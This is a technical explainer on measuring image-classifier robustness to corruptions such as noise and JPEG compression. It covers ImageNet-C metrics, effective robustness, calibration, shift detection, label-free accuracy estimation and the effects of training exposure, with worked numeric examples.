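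The 2019 results for ResNet-50 are a good worked example, though only of historical interest as a measure of what classifiers can do. Its corruption errors were 77 for JPEG and 80 for Gaussian noise. Multiplying these by AlexNet's average errors gives ResNet-50's own average errors, apart from some rounding:

| Error rate | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% | |
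| JPEG, average of five levels | 60.7% | 46.7% | CE 77 |
| JPEG, rise above clean | 17.2 points | 22.8 points | Relative CE 132 |
| Gaussian noise, average of five levels | 88.6% | 70.9% | CE 80 |
| Gaussian noise, rise above clean | 45.1 points | 47.0 points | Relative CE 104 |

ResNet-50 looks better than AlexNet on the first measure and worse on the second because it started 19.6 points ahead in accuracy. JPEG compression reduced this lead to 14.0 points and noise reduced it to 17.7, so ResNet-50 still made fewer errors on the corrupted images but lost more accuracy than AlexNet did.

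The relative measure penalizes accurate models because they have more correct answers to lose. AlexNet classified 56.5% of clean images correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 76.1% correctly. JPEG compression reduced each network's accuracy by about 30% of its clean value. Noise reduced AlexNet's accuracy by 80% of its clean value and ResNet-50's by only 62%. ResNet-50's relative score of 104 for noise is therefore weak evidence that it was more fragile than AlexNet.

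The scores can still show real differences between models. DenseNet-121 had a clean error of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, but it had a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7) and a lower relative mCE (92.8 against 105.0). A tester who looked only at clean accuracy would have picked ResNet-50, which did worse on corrupted images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors to adjust for difficulty, and note that any reference model would work. The division also changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet made fewer errors on JPEG images than on noisy ones, so one percentage point of error adds 1.65 to the JPEG score and 1.13 to the noise score.

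Scaling errors by those of a reference network can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has average errors of 40% on JPEG images and 80% on noisy ones, and model B has 50% and 68%. Model B has the lower plain average (59% against 60%), but model A has the lower average corruption error (78.1 against 79.6). Xu and colleagues object more generally that such a scale reflects the quirks of the reference network. For a new dataset, where there are no published scores to match, plain error rates are easier to interpret.

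### Accuracy drop and effective robustness

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the corrupted test set. Taori and colleagues show the weakness of this measure with two hypothetical models. The first falls from 80% to 75%, a drop of 5 points, and the second from 90% to 76%, a drop of 14. They call the first model more robust, but the second is more accurate on the shifted data and is therefore the better choice for that data.

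Dividing by clean performance has a similar problem, because a network with weaker clean performance can get a higher score. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) compared four small networks on seven sets of medical images under five corruptions, including noise and JPEG compression. ABMIL kept the largest share of its clean performance, 96%, while ZACH-ViT kept 92%. But ABMIL's clean performance was weaker on most datasets. ZACH-ViT ranked first on average in actual performance on the corrupted images, and ABMIL ranked third.

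Their scores for two-class tasks were areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. A model that fell from 0.60 to 0.50 would therefore have kept 83% of its score even though it could no longer tell the classes apart.

Effective robustness asks whether a model does better on the shifted data than its clean accuracy would predict. If acc₁ is a model's clean accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted test set, then

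$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where β is the accuracy that an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy would be expected to reach. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 models trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, with no special measures for robustness. They converted both accuracies to logits, fitted a straight line and converted the predictions back.

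Suppose the fitted line halves the odds of a right answer. A model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, so its predicted accuracy is 66.7%. A model with 90% clean accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, so its predicted accuracy is 81.8%. The first model in the invented pair then has an effective robustness of +8.3 points, and the second has −5.8.

A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a poor choice. One ResNet-50 in the study was trained against strong adversarial examples, which reduced its clean accuracy to 47.9%. It averaged 23.9% on corrupted images, while AlexNet averaged 21.6% despite a higher clean accuracy of 56.5%. The adversarially trained network therefore did better than its clean accuracy would suggest, but it was still far less accurate on corrupted images than an ordinary ResNet-50, which averaged 41.6%.

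To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data when a training method is applied to a given network. (It is unrelated to relative corruption error.) They expect a useful method to improve both measures. Two other versions of ResNet-50 did so:

| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Relative robustness | Effective robustness on ImageNet-C |
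|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 41.6% | | |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort training images | 75.8% | 58.3% | +16.7 | +14.2 |
| Trained on four of the test's own corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | +10.2 | +13.3 |

The last two networks have similar effective robustness, although one is 6.5 points more accurate on corrupted images. The other network's accuracy is compared with a lower prediction, which is lower only because its clean accuracy fell.

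The main practical difficulty with effective robustness is fitting the baseline. A tester can use dozens of published models for ImageNet, but for a private dataset would have to train perhaps ten or more ordinary models of different sizes. Even then, the line may fit badly or depend on the type of network. With only two or three models, it is more honest to report both accuracies and leave out effective robustness.

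### Flip probability

Some noise is too weak to affect accuracy much but still makes a classifier change its answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this with the flip probability. For noise, the tester makes several slightly noisy copies of each image and counts how often the predicted label differs from the label for the clean image:

$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f(x^{(i)}_j)\ne f(x^{(i)}_1)\right]$$

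Here m is the number of images, and the bracket equals 1 when the labels differ. The first version of each image is clean and the other n − 1 are noisy. For gradual changes, such as a slow tilt, the metric compares each frame with the one before it. AlexNet's flip probability for weak Gaussian noise was 23.65%, and ResNet-50's was 59% of that, or about 14%.

The measure needs no true labels, so a tester can use it on images from a live service. However, it measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a classifier that gives every image the same label gets a perfect score of zero. Shen and colleagues found that one of two networks was more accurate under noise while the other changed its answers less.

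Flips can also be common when accuracy barely changes. If noise makes 10 of 100 predictions go from right to wrong and 8 go from wrong to right, accuracy drops by only 2 points, but at least 18 predicted labels have changed.

### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which classifier to use on a known mix of inputs | Accuracy at the measured levels, weighted by frequency |
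| Whether to improve the inputs, for example by compressing less | Accuracy drop at the levels in use |
| How a model compares with published ImageNet-C results | Corruption error and mCE |
| Whether newer models lose less accuracy than an older one | Relative corruption error, with the clean errors beside it |
| Whether a training method helps a given network | Relative robustness |
| Whether it helps more than a general gain in accuracy would | Effective robustness |
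| Whether near-identical inputs will get the same label | Flip probability |

### Sampling error and repeated noise

Accuracy measured on a test set has a margin of error because the test set is a sample. For accuracy p on n independent images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). AgroVisNet's test set has 1,870 images, so its accuracy of 67.33% at noise level 3 has a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval of about 65% to 69%. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the interval for the same accuracy would be less than half a point either side.

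This formula works poorly near 0% and 100%, where an exact binomial method such as the Clopper–Pearson interval is better. In its main run on clean images, AgroVisNet made 9 errors in 1,870, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.9% for its error rate. Corrupting these 1,870 images at five levels produces 9,350 images that are not independent, so the tester can estimate the margin of error for an average over levels by repeatedly resampling the original images, keeping all the copies of each image together.

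Random noise adds another source of variation, because a second draw can change some answers. Let q be the probability, over noise draws, that the classifier gets a particular image right. If the tester averages R draws for each image, the variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(q)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{R}\right)$$

Suppose a classifier gets 55% of images right under every noise draw, 20% wrong under every draw, and 25% right half the time. With 1,870 images, the standard error of its accuracy is 1.08 percentage points with one draw per image and 0.93 with ten. Extra draws help much less than extra images would because they reduce only the variance from the noise.

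In the same example, results from different draws would have a standard deviation of only 0.58 points. Reporting that figure as the full uncertainty would understate it by almost half.

To make the noise repeatable, *AegisBench* computes a separate random seed from each image's name, the corruption, the level and a global seed. Seeds computed with Python's built-in hash function can change between runs unless the user fixes a setting, because the function otherwise gives different values for the same text. Zhang and colleagues fixed this setting because their corruptions would otherwise have changed between runs even with every other seed set correctly.

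### Comparing two models

Two models should be tested on exactly the same corrupted images, and the tester should look at the images on which they disagree. Suppose that, out of 1,870 images, only model A is right on 120 and only model B is right on 80. Model A is ahead by 40 images, or 2.1 points. If b and c are the two counts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

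which is 0.75 points here, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the same lead would look inconclusive.

This calculation compares two trained models. Showing that one design or training method is better also requires training several models with each. Mandal and colleagues trained AgroVisNet and six other networks five times each and compared their clean accuracies. AgroVisNet was more accurate than each of the others in all five runs. The differences were significant under a t-test but not under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

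The Wilcoxon test could not have given a two-sided p-value below 0.05 with five runs. Even when all five differences are in the same direction, the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. With the correction that Mandal and colleagues used for six comparisons, at least eight runs would be needed to fall below 0.05, even if every difference were in the same direction. The same limit applies to comparisons on corrupted images.

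### What averages hide

AgroVisNet lost an average of 26 points of accuracy across five corruptions, but it lost 7.7 points under JPEG compression and 43.2 under increased brightness. An average also depends on how many similar corruptions the list contains. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are types of noise, so noise makes up a fifth of the mCE and JPEG compression a fifteenth. Adding another type of noise would favour noise-resistant models.

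Averages over classes can hide which mistakes a classifier makes. Of AgroVisNet's 9 errors on clean images, 7 were leaves wrongly labelled as having flea-beetle damage. If noise made this error more common, farmers might spray healthy plants, and overall accuracy would not show why.

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reports that a vision transformer made an average of 24.1 errors per class at level 5 under both Gaussian noise and reduced contrast. The most common wrong label accounted for 18% of the errors under noise and 58% under reduced contrast.

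It is therefore useful to report recall for each class (the share of its examples that the classifier labels correctly) and the most common confusions. These figures have wide margins of error. AgroVisNet's test set has 152 images of flea-beetle damage, so a recall of 67% would have a 95% interval of about 60% to 74%.

### What to report

- The source, format and size of the original data, and the order of corruption, resizing and normalisation.
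- The software and the actual settings at each level, such as the JPEG quality factor or the noise's standard deviation and scale.
- How the tester chose the levels, and whether this was before seeing any results.
- Clean accuracy and accuracy at every level of every corruption, with the number of test examples and margins of error.
- The weights behind any average, and the reference model behind any corruption error.
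- The random seeds, the number of noise draws and the number of training runs.
- Recall and common confusions for each class, at least at the levels that matter in use.
- Any of the tested corruptions known to be in the training data.

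## Testing confidence estimates and shift alarms with corrupted data

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, usually the highest probability they assign to any class. In live use, operators do not yet know the right answers, so they often rely on these confidences and on alarms that compare new inputs with old ones. Corrupted test sets are useful for testing both because the tester still has the labels and can measure how far accuracy has fallen.

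### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, the tester sorts the answers into buckets by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bucket with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bucket:

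$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

Here N is the number of answers and |B| the number in one bucket. This invented example has 1,000 images, before and after a tester adds noise:

| Images | Confidence bucket | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Above 90% | 600 | 95% | 570 (95%) |
| Clean | 50% to 90% | 400 | 70% | 280 (70%) |
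| Noisy | Above 90% | 500 | 95% | 400 (80%) |
| Noisy | 50% to 90% | 500 | 70% | 250 (50%) |

The ECE is 0 on the clean images and 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.175 on the noisy ones. Accuracy fell by 20 points, from 85% to 65%, but average confidence fell by only 2.5 points, from 85% to 82.5%, so an operator who monitored only confidence would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

Testers should report accuracy alongside ECE, because a classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, if 30% of images show cats, a classifier that answers "cat" every time with 30% confidence has an ECE of zero.

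The best-known early study is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, in which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers on 16 types of corruption at five severity levels. They also trained networks to predict clicks on online advertisements, then replaced a growing share of the categorical values with random ones. They compared an ordinary network with several remedies. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on clean data, which changes the confidences but not the labels. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, ten in this case. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages over many runs. The table gives the ECE over all the corrupted versions of each test set:

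| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |

Calibration generally worsened as corruption became more severe, regardless of method. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images but much less well on badly corrupted ones, and on the click data it did worse than no correction. Good calibration on clean data was therefore a poor predictor of calibration on corrupted data. Ensembles did best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

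*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern for a DenseNet-121. On corrupted ImageNet images, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by 24.6 percentage points on average, and by 8.5 points after temperature scaling. The ECE can't be smaller than this gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall average but not in the ECE. All these networks are now old, so a tester should measure the calibration of a current classifier directly.

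### Detecting a shift

A shift alarm compares a batch of new inputs with a reference set and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Images contain too many pixel values to compare easily, so most detectors first reduce each image to a few numbers. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of doing this and got the best overall results from the classifier's own output probabilities. With ten classes, the test works as follows:

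1. Run the classifier on both sets of images and record the ten probabilities for each image.
2. For one class, plot the share of images whose probability is below each possible value, with one curve per set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.
3. Repeat for the other classes and convert each gap to a p-value.
4. Raise the alarm if any p-value is below 0.05/10, or 0.005. Dividing by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of a false alarm to about 5% or less.

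For n reference images and m new ones, a gap is significant at level α if it exceeds roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(\alpha/2)}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

With α = 0.005 and 10,000 reference images, the alarm goes off when the gap exceeds 0.17 for 100 new images, 0.057 for 1,000 or 0.024 for 10,000. A very small difference can therefore set off the alarm if the batch is large enough.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, presumably on the 0–255 scale, to 10%, 50% or all of the new images. The strongest noise is about as strong as level 5 of ImageNet-C. The table shows how often the alarm went off:

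| Standard deviation | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 0% | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| 100 | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |

Each figure appears to cover 30 tests (two datasets, three shares of noisy images and five random splits), so the 10% for the weakest noise would be three alarms, hardly more than the one or two that chance could produce. The figures also combine batches that were entirely noisy with batches in which 90% of the images were clean. The method would need fewer images if all of them were noisy.

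Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a faster detector on ImageNet. It uses only the classifier's confidence, which they measure by how concentrated the probabilities are on a few classes. The detector uses 49,000 ordinary images to compute ten confidence thresholds, each with a minimum share of ordinary images that should exceed it. If at least 40% should exceed a threshold but only 30% of a new batch do, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. The detector averages the ten shortfalls and tests whether the average is significantly above zero.

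The tests used batches of 10 to 1,000 images and several kinds of shift, including Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 1, rotation, zooming out and adversarial changes. The main measure was ROC-AUC for telling shifted batches from ordinary ones, where guessing gives 50%. Across all the shifts, with batches of 50, the new detector scored 94% to 95% on three networks, compared with 82% to 89% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on output probabilities. With batches of 10, the new detector scored 78% to 89%. With batches of 1,000, both methods were close to perfect.

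The new detector responds only when confidence falls, so it could easily miss a corruption like the one in the calibration example, where accuracy dropped by 20 points while confidence barely moved.

### Detectable shifts and harmful shifts

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also measured how many percentage points of accuracy each level of noise cost their three networks:

| Standard deviation | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV3-S | ViT-T |
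|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 24.6 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 53.2 |
| 1.0 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 74.9 |

ResNet-50 still classified 46% of images correctly with noise at a standard deviation of 1, which would overwhelm most images on the 0–1 pixel scale, so the noise was probably added after normalisation. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise was a modest problem for ResNet-50 and a serious one for ViT-T. An alarm based only on the pixels would give the same result for both models.

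Some shifts are easy to detect and do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from angles covering half of a full circle, and tested it on photographs from the other half. The alarm went off, but accuracy did not drop. It also went off on the original MNIST split, where the sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set than in the test set, a difference that was also harmless.

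Accuracy can also fall without any change in the distribution of output probabilities. Suppose noise makes a classifier mistake 10% of cats for dogs and 10% of dogs for cats, with the same confidence as before. If cats and dogs are equally common, the output probabilities can have exactly the same distribution as on clean images, so a test on those probabilities can't detect the problem. Concept shift is even harder to detect, because the inputs may not change at all.

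To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. They then label the images it most confidently classifies as new and measure the original classifier's accuracy on them. This required labeling 0.1% to 1% of the images. The check is deliberately pessimistic because it uses the most unusual images.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy has dropped by more than a margin the user sets, without requiring new labels. The test uses features of the classifier's output and returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive". An inconclusive result is not proof that the classifier is unsafe.

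### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues go further and estimate the accuracy itself. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled clean images that it did not train on.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of clean images below it equals that error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled new images. The share below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

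In the earlier example, the classifier gets 150 of 1,000 clean images wrong. Suppose 150 clean images have a confidence below 66%, so the threshold is 66%. If 330 of the 1,000 noisy images fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 67%, close to the true 65%. Average confidence would have given 82.5%. The method works as long as the number of images below the threshold rises and falls with the number of errors, even if they aren't the same images.

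The next table gives the average error of three estimates, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The disagreement method trains the same network twice and estimates the error rate as the share of images on which the two versions disagree. Entity-13 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's categories into broader classes. Their "new types" are kinds of object missing from training, as polar bears would be for a classifier that learned "bear" only from brown bears.

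| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Entity-13, familiar types | 10.9 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Entity-13, new types | 21.6 | 20.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar types | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.2 |
| Nonliving-26, new types | 29.9 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

The threshold method was the best of the three in every row, and it did about as well on natural ImageNet shifts as on corruptions. But its error on new types was two to three times its error on familiar ones, so a good result on corrupted images would have been misleading about new types. Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, gives a likely reason. A classifier's probabilities reflect how much the known classes overlap, but they are poor indicators of whether an input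 is unlike anything in the training data.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every shift, because labelled old data and unlabelled new data don't determine the new accuracy unless the user assumes something about how the data changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, and then more of them will leave. But it may also fall because a database fault has replaced some people's listening figures with zero, which doesn't make them any more likely to leave.

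Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and tried two estimators. Importance weighting gives more weight to old rows that resemble the new ones, and assumes that people with the same recorded activity behave as before. Optimal transport matches new rows to old ones and carries over the old labels, which assumes that the records changed but the outcomes did not. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

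| Change | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A corruption test resembles the database fault because the tester alters the inputs and keeps the labels. Optimal transport would look like the better estimator in such a test, but it was by far the worse one when people's behaviour changed.

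*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports better results with a form of optimal transport. Most of the method's errors stayed below 0.1, and changes in the mix of predicted labels affected it less than they affected average confidence. The method uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference, so it probably depends on the true mix staying similar.

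### Learning from corrupted tables

Corrupted data can also be the training material for an estimator. Schelter and colleagues, who later built Jenga, published such a method in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020). The bank BBVA describes the steps in the documentation for its own version:

1. Apply corruptions to labelled rows that the classifier did not train on.
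2. Run the classifier on each corrupted copy, and record its accuracy and the percentiles of its output probabilities.
3. Train a regression model to predict the accuracy from the percentiles.
4. In use, compute the percentiles for the new unlabelled rows and let the regression model estimate the accuracy.

In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models*, Redyuk, Rukat and colleagues tested an early version with two classifiers, three datasets and four kinds of corruption, including missing values, outliers and swapped columns. The performance estimates were off by an average of 0.01 in most cases. But the user has to specify the expected kinds of corruption in advance, and Redyuk and colleagues left unseen kinds and combinations of kinds to future work.

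Other studies suggest that this is a serious limitation. *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022) trained estimators on artificial changes to ten tabular datasets. Estimators based on measures of how far the data had shifted did not carry over to unfamiliar domains, though models that predict the classifier's errors did consistently better. In *Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory and colleagues fitted regression models to synthetic shifts in images and found that common measures of distance between datasets did not reliably predict accuracy on natural shifts. Garg and colleagues fitted a confidence-based estimator to labelled shifts of familiar types of animal and applied it to new types. The fitting reduced its average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but their threshold method had an error of 10.2 without such fitting.

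Leest and colleagues wait until a fault occurs and then build the corruption to match it. If the system's logs show that ages are missing from 60% of current rows, they remove ages from old labelled rows at the same rate. They also reweight the old rows to match the current population, using only columns that the fault did not affect. In tests with missing values across the twelve TableShift datasets, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 5.8 for optimal transport. These results assume that engineers have identified the fault correctly.

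Even then, the method can miss a change that isn't logged. In a simulated twelve-week run of the subscriber model, where true labels arrived 37 days late, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled. In week 6 it was useful for avoiding an overreaction to a database fault that affected many rows, because it showed that repairing the fault would have gained little.

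A tester can check an estimator by hiding the labels of a corrupted set, estimating the classifier's accuracy and comparing the estimate with the true accuracy. The best test uses kinds of corruption that weren't used to build the estimator, plus at least one natural shift. The estimate should also be more accurate than one from a small labelled sample. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, labelling 200 random new examples gives an estimate with a typical error of about 2.3 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. That is about as accurate as the threshold method on corrupted ImageNet images, and far more accurate than that method on new types of object.

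## Telling robustness from exposure in training

Exposure means that the training data included a corruption or something close to it. A classifier may do well on noisy images because of exposure to noise, or because it can handle inputs unlike its training data. The test score can be the same in both cases, but a classifier that handles unfamiliar inputs may also handle a camera fault that nobody has tested, while one that has only learned to handle Gaussian noise may not.

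### The rule against training on the test corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to measure performance on corruptions that are new to the model. They compare this with how easily people cope with a new Instagram filter. They warn that researchers who fit a model to the test's own corruptions will overestimate its robustness.

Researchers should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and should say so if they do. They can tune a method on the four validation corruptions, use ordinary cropping and mirroring, and add other training sets.

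*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) follows the rule on disclosure by printing a score in brackets whenever the model trained on one of the test's corruptions. The results also show that a model can benefit from exposure without training on any of the 15 test corruptions. Training a ResNet-50 on speckle noise, a validation corruption that adds more noise to brighter pixels, raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 29% to 55%. Average accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise rose only from 42.3% to about 44.6%. About three-quarters of the improvement in the overall ImageNet-C score came from the three noise corruptions.

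Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, consider the validation corruptions too similar to the test corruptions to be much use. They recommend splitting corruption types into training, validation and test groups, as with any other data, and making sure that the types in one group don't resemble those in another.

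### When training on one corruption helps with others

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic results, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort images into 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained nine of them on one kind of image each, such as ordinary colour photographs, blurred images or images with uniform noise. Five or six people also took most of the networks' tests, seeing each image for a fifth of a second.

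Networks trained on a distortion consistently beat people on it by a large margin, but the training rarely improved their performance on other distortions and sometimes worsened it. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people.

More varied training did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Each network did well on the eight kinds it had seen but classified only 11% to 14% of images with the missing noise correctly, where guessing would give about 6%. A network trained on the missing noise got over 70% right, so the noisy images contained enough information to classify them.

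Hendrycks and Dietterich got similarly disappointing results with stability training, which teaches a network to give a noisy image the same class probabilities as the clean original. They trained an already trained ResNet-50 for five more passes through the data with uniform noise, using three noise strengths and three weights for the stability objective. All nine combinations had a worse mean corruption error than the original network's 76.7, and none improved even on the noise corruptions.

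Rusak and colleagues got much better results from Gaussian noise. They also started with a trained ResNet-50, but they added noise to only half of the images in each training batch and treated the strength of the noise as a setting to tune. The best standard deviation was about 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, which is stronger than ImageNet-C's level 5. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels:

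| Training | Clean images | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Fog | Average of the 12 corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 29 | 53 | 46 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise at the test's own five strengths | 76.1 | 67 | 60 | 45 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise at 0.5 | 75.9 | 58 | 62 | 44 | 47.1 |

Training on noise therefore helped with JPEG compression and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. This is probably because both corruptions damage fine detail, so a network that relies less on it does better on both. Accuracy on fog fell slightly, consistent with earlier results from Yin and colleagues.

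The second and third rows also show that choosing a network by its noise score alone can mean choosing the one that is less robust to other corruptions. The network trained at the noise strengths used in the test was 9 points better on Gaussian noise than the one trained at 0.5, but about 2 points worse on the other 12 corruptions.

### Similarity between training and test images

Mintun and colleagues offer the best general explanation of when such training transfers. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained networks on images made by overlaying altered copies of a photograph. Some networks were trained on copies with geometric changes, such as shifts, and others on copies with changed colours. None were trained on motion blur, but the networks trained on geometric changes did much better on it than a network with ordinary training, while colour changes did not help. Overlaying slightly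 shifted copies produces something that looks like blur.

To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a network with ordinary training. If h(x) is the list of numbers that this layer produces for image x, they describe a transformation t by the average change it causes:

$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big]$$

They then took a large sample A of the transformations used in training and found the one closest to the average effect of the test corruption c:

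$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|\,g(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[g(c)]\,\big\|$$

They use the closest transformation rather than the average one because a few similar training examples can be enough to reduce errors. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

One study tried all 512 combinations of nine basic image changes as training schemes for CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 test corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and its error rate on that corruption was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption generally did better on it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because one number can't describe it well when images already differ so much in brightness.

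If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least similar to ImageNet-C, with strengths that gave a ResNet-50 with ordinary training about the same error rate on both sets. They chose the set before looking at how the different training methods performed on it. The table shows how many percentage points of error each method removed compared with ordinary training:

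| Training method | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept 60% of its improvement on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth. The learned noise method from Rusak and colleagues kept about 40%. The figures for the last two rows are less exact because those models came from other researchers and had different training settings.

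Five other models, whose robustness did not come mainly from training on distorted images, showed no consistent decline on the new corruptions. Three of them did better on the new set than on ImageNet-C, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

These results help explain the earlier disagreement. Training on a corruption reliably helps with that corruption, and usually with others that affect images in a similar way. The strength of the corruption and the rest of the training also affect how much the benefit extends to other corruptions.

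Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise than they did. Geirhos and colleagues also added their uniform noise to grey images with only 30% of their original contrast, which made it more than three times as strong relative to the image. Training from scratch may have mattered too, since Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they tried it. Hendrycks and Dietterich may have used noise that was too weak. If their strongest uniform noise, with limits of ±0.1, was on the 0–1 scale, it had a standard deviation of only 0.058, which is weaker than level 1. The studies also differed in their networks and training objectives, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time to find out which mattered most.

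### Training data from the web

A researcher who trains on ImageNet can at least leave noise and heavy compression out of the training code. Keeping them out of images collected from the web is much harder. In *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues argue that blur, noise and JPEG artefacts are already common in such collections, so ImageNet-C no longer tests modern models on anything new. The benchmark is named after LAION, a collection of captioned web images, one version of which has about 400 million.

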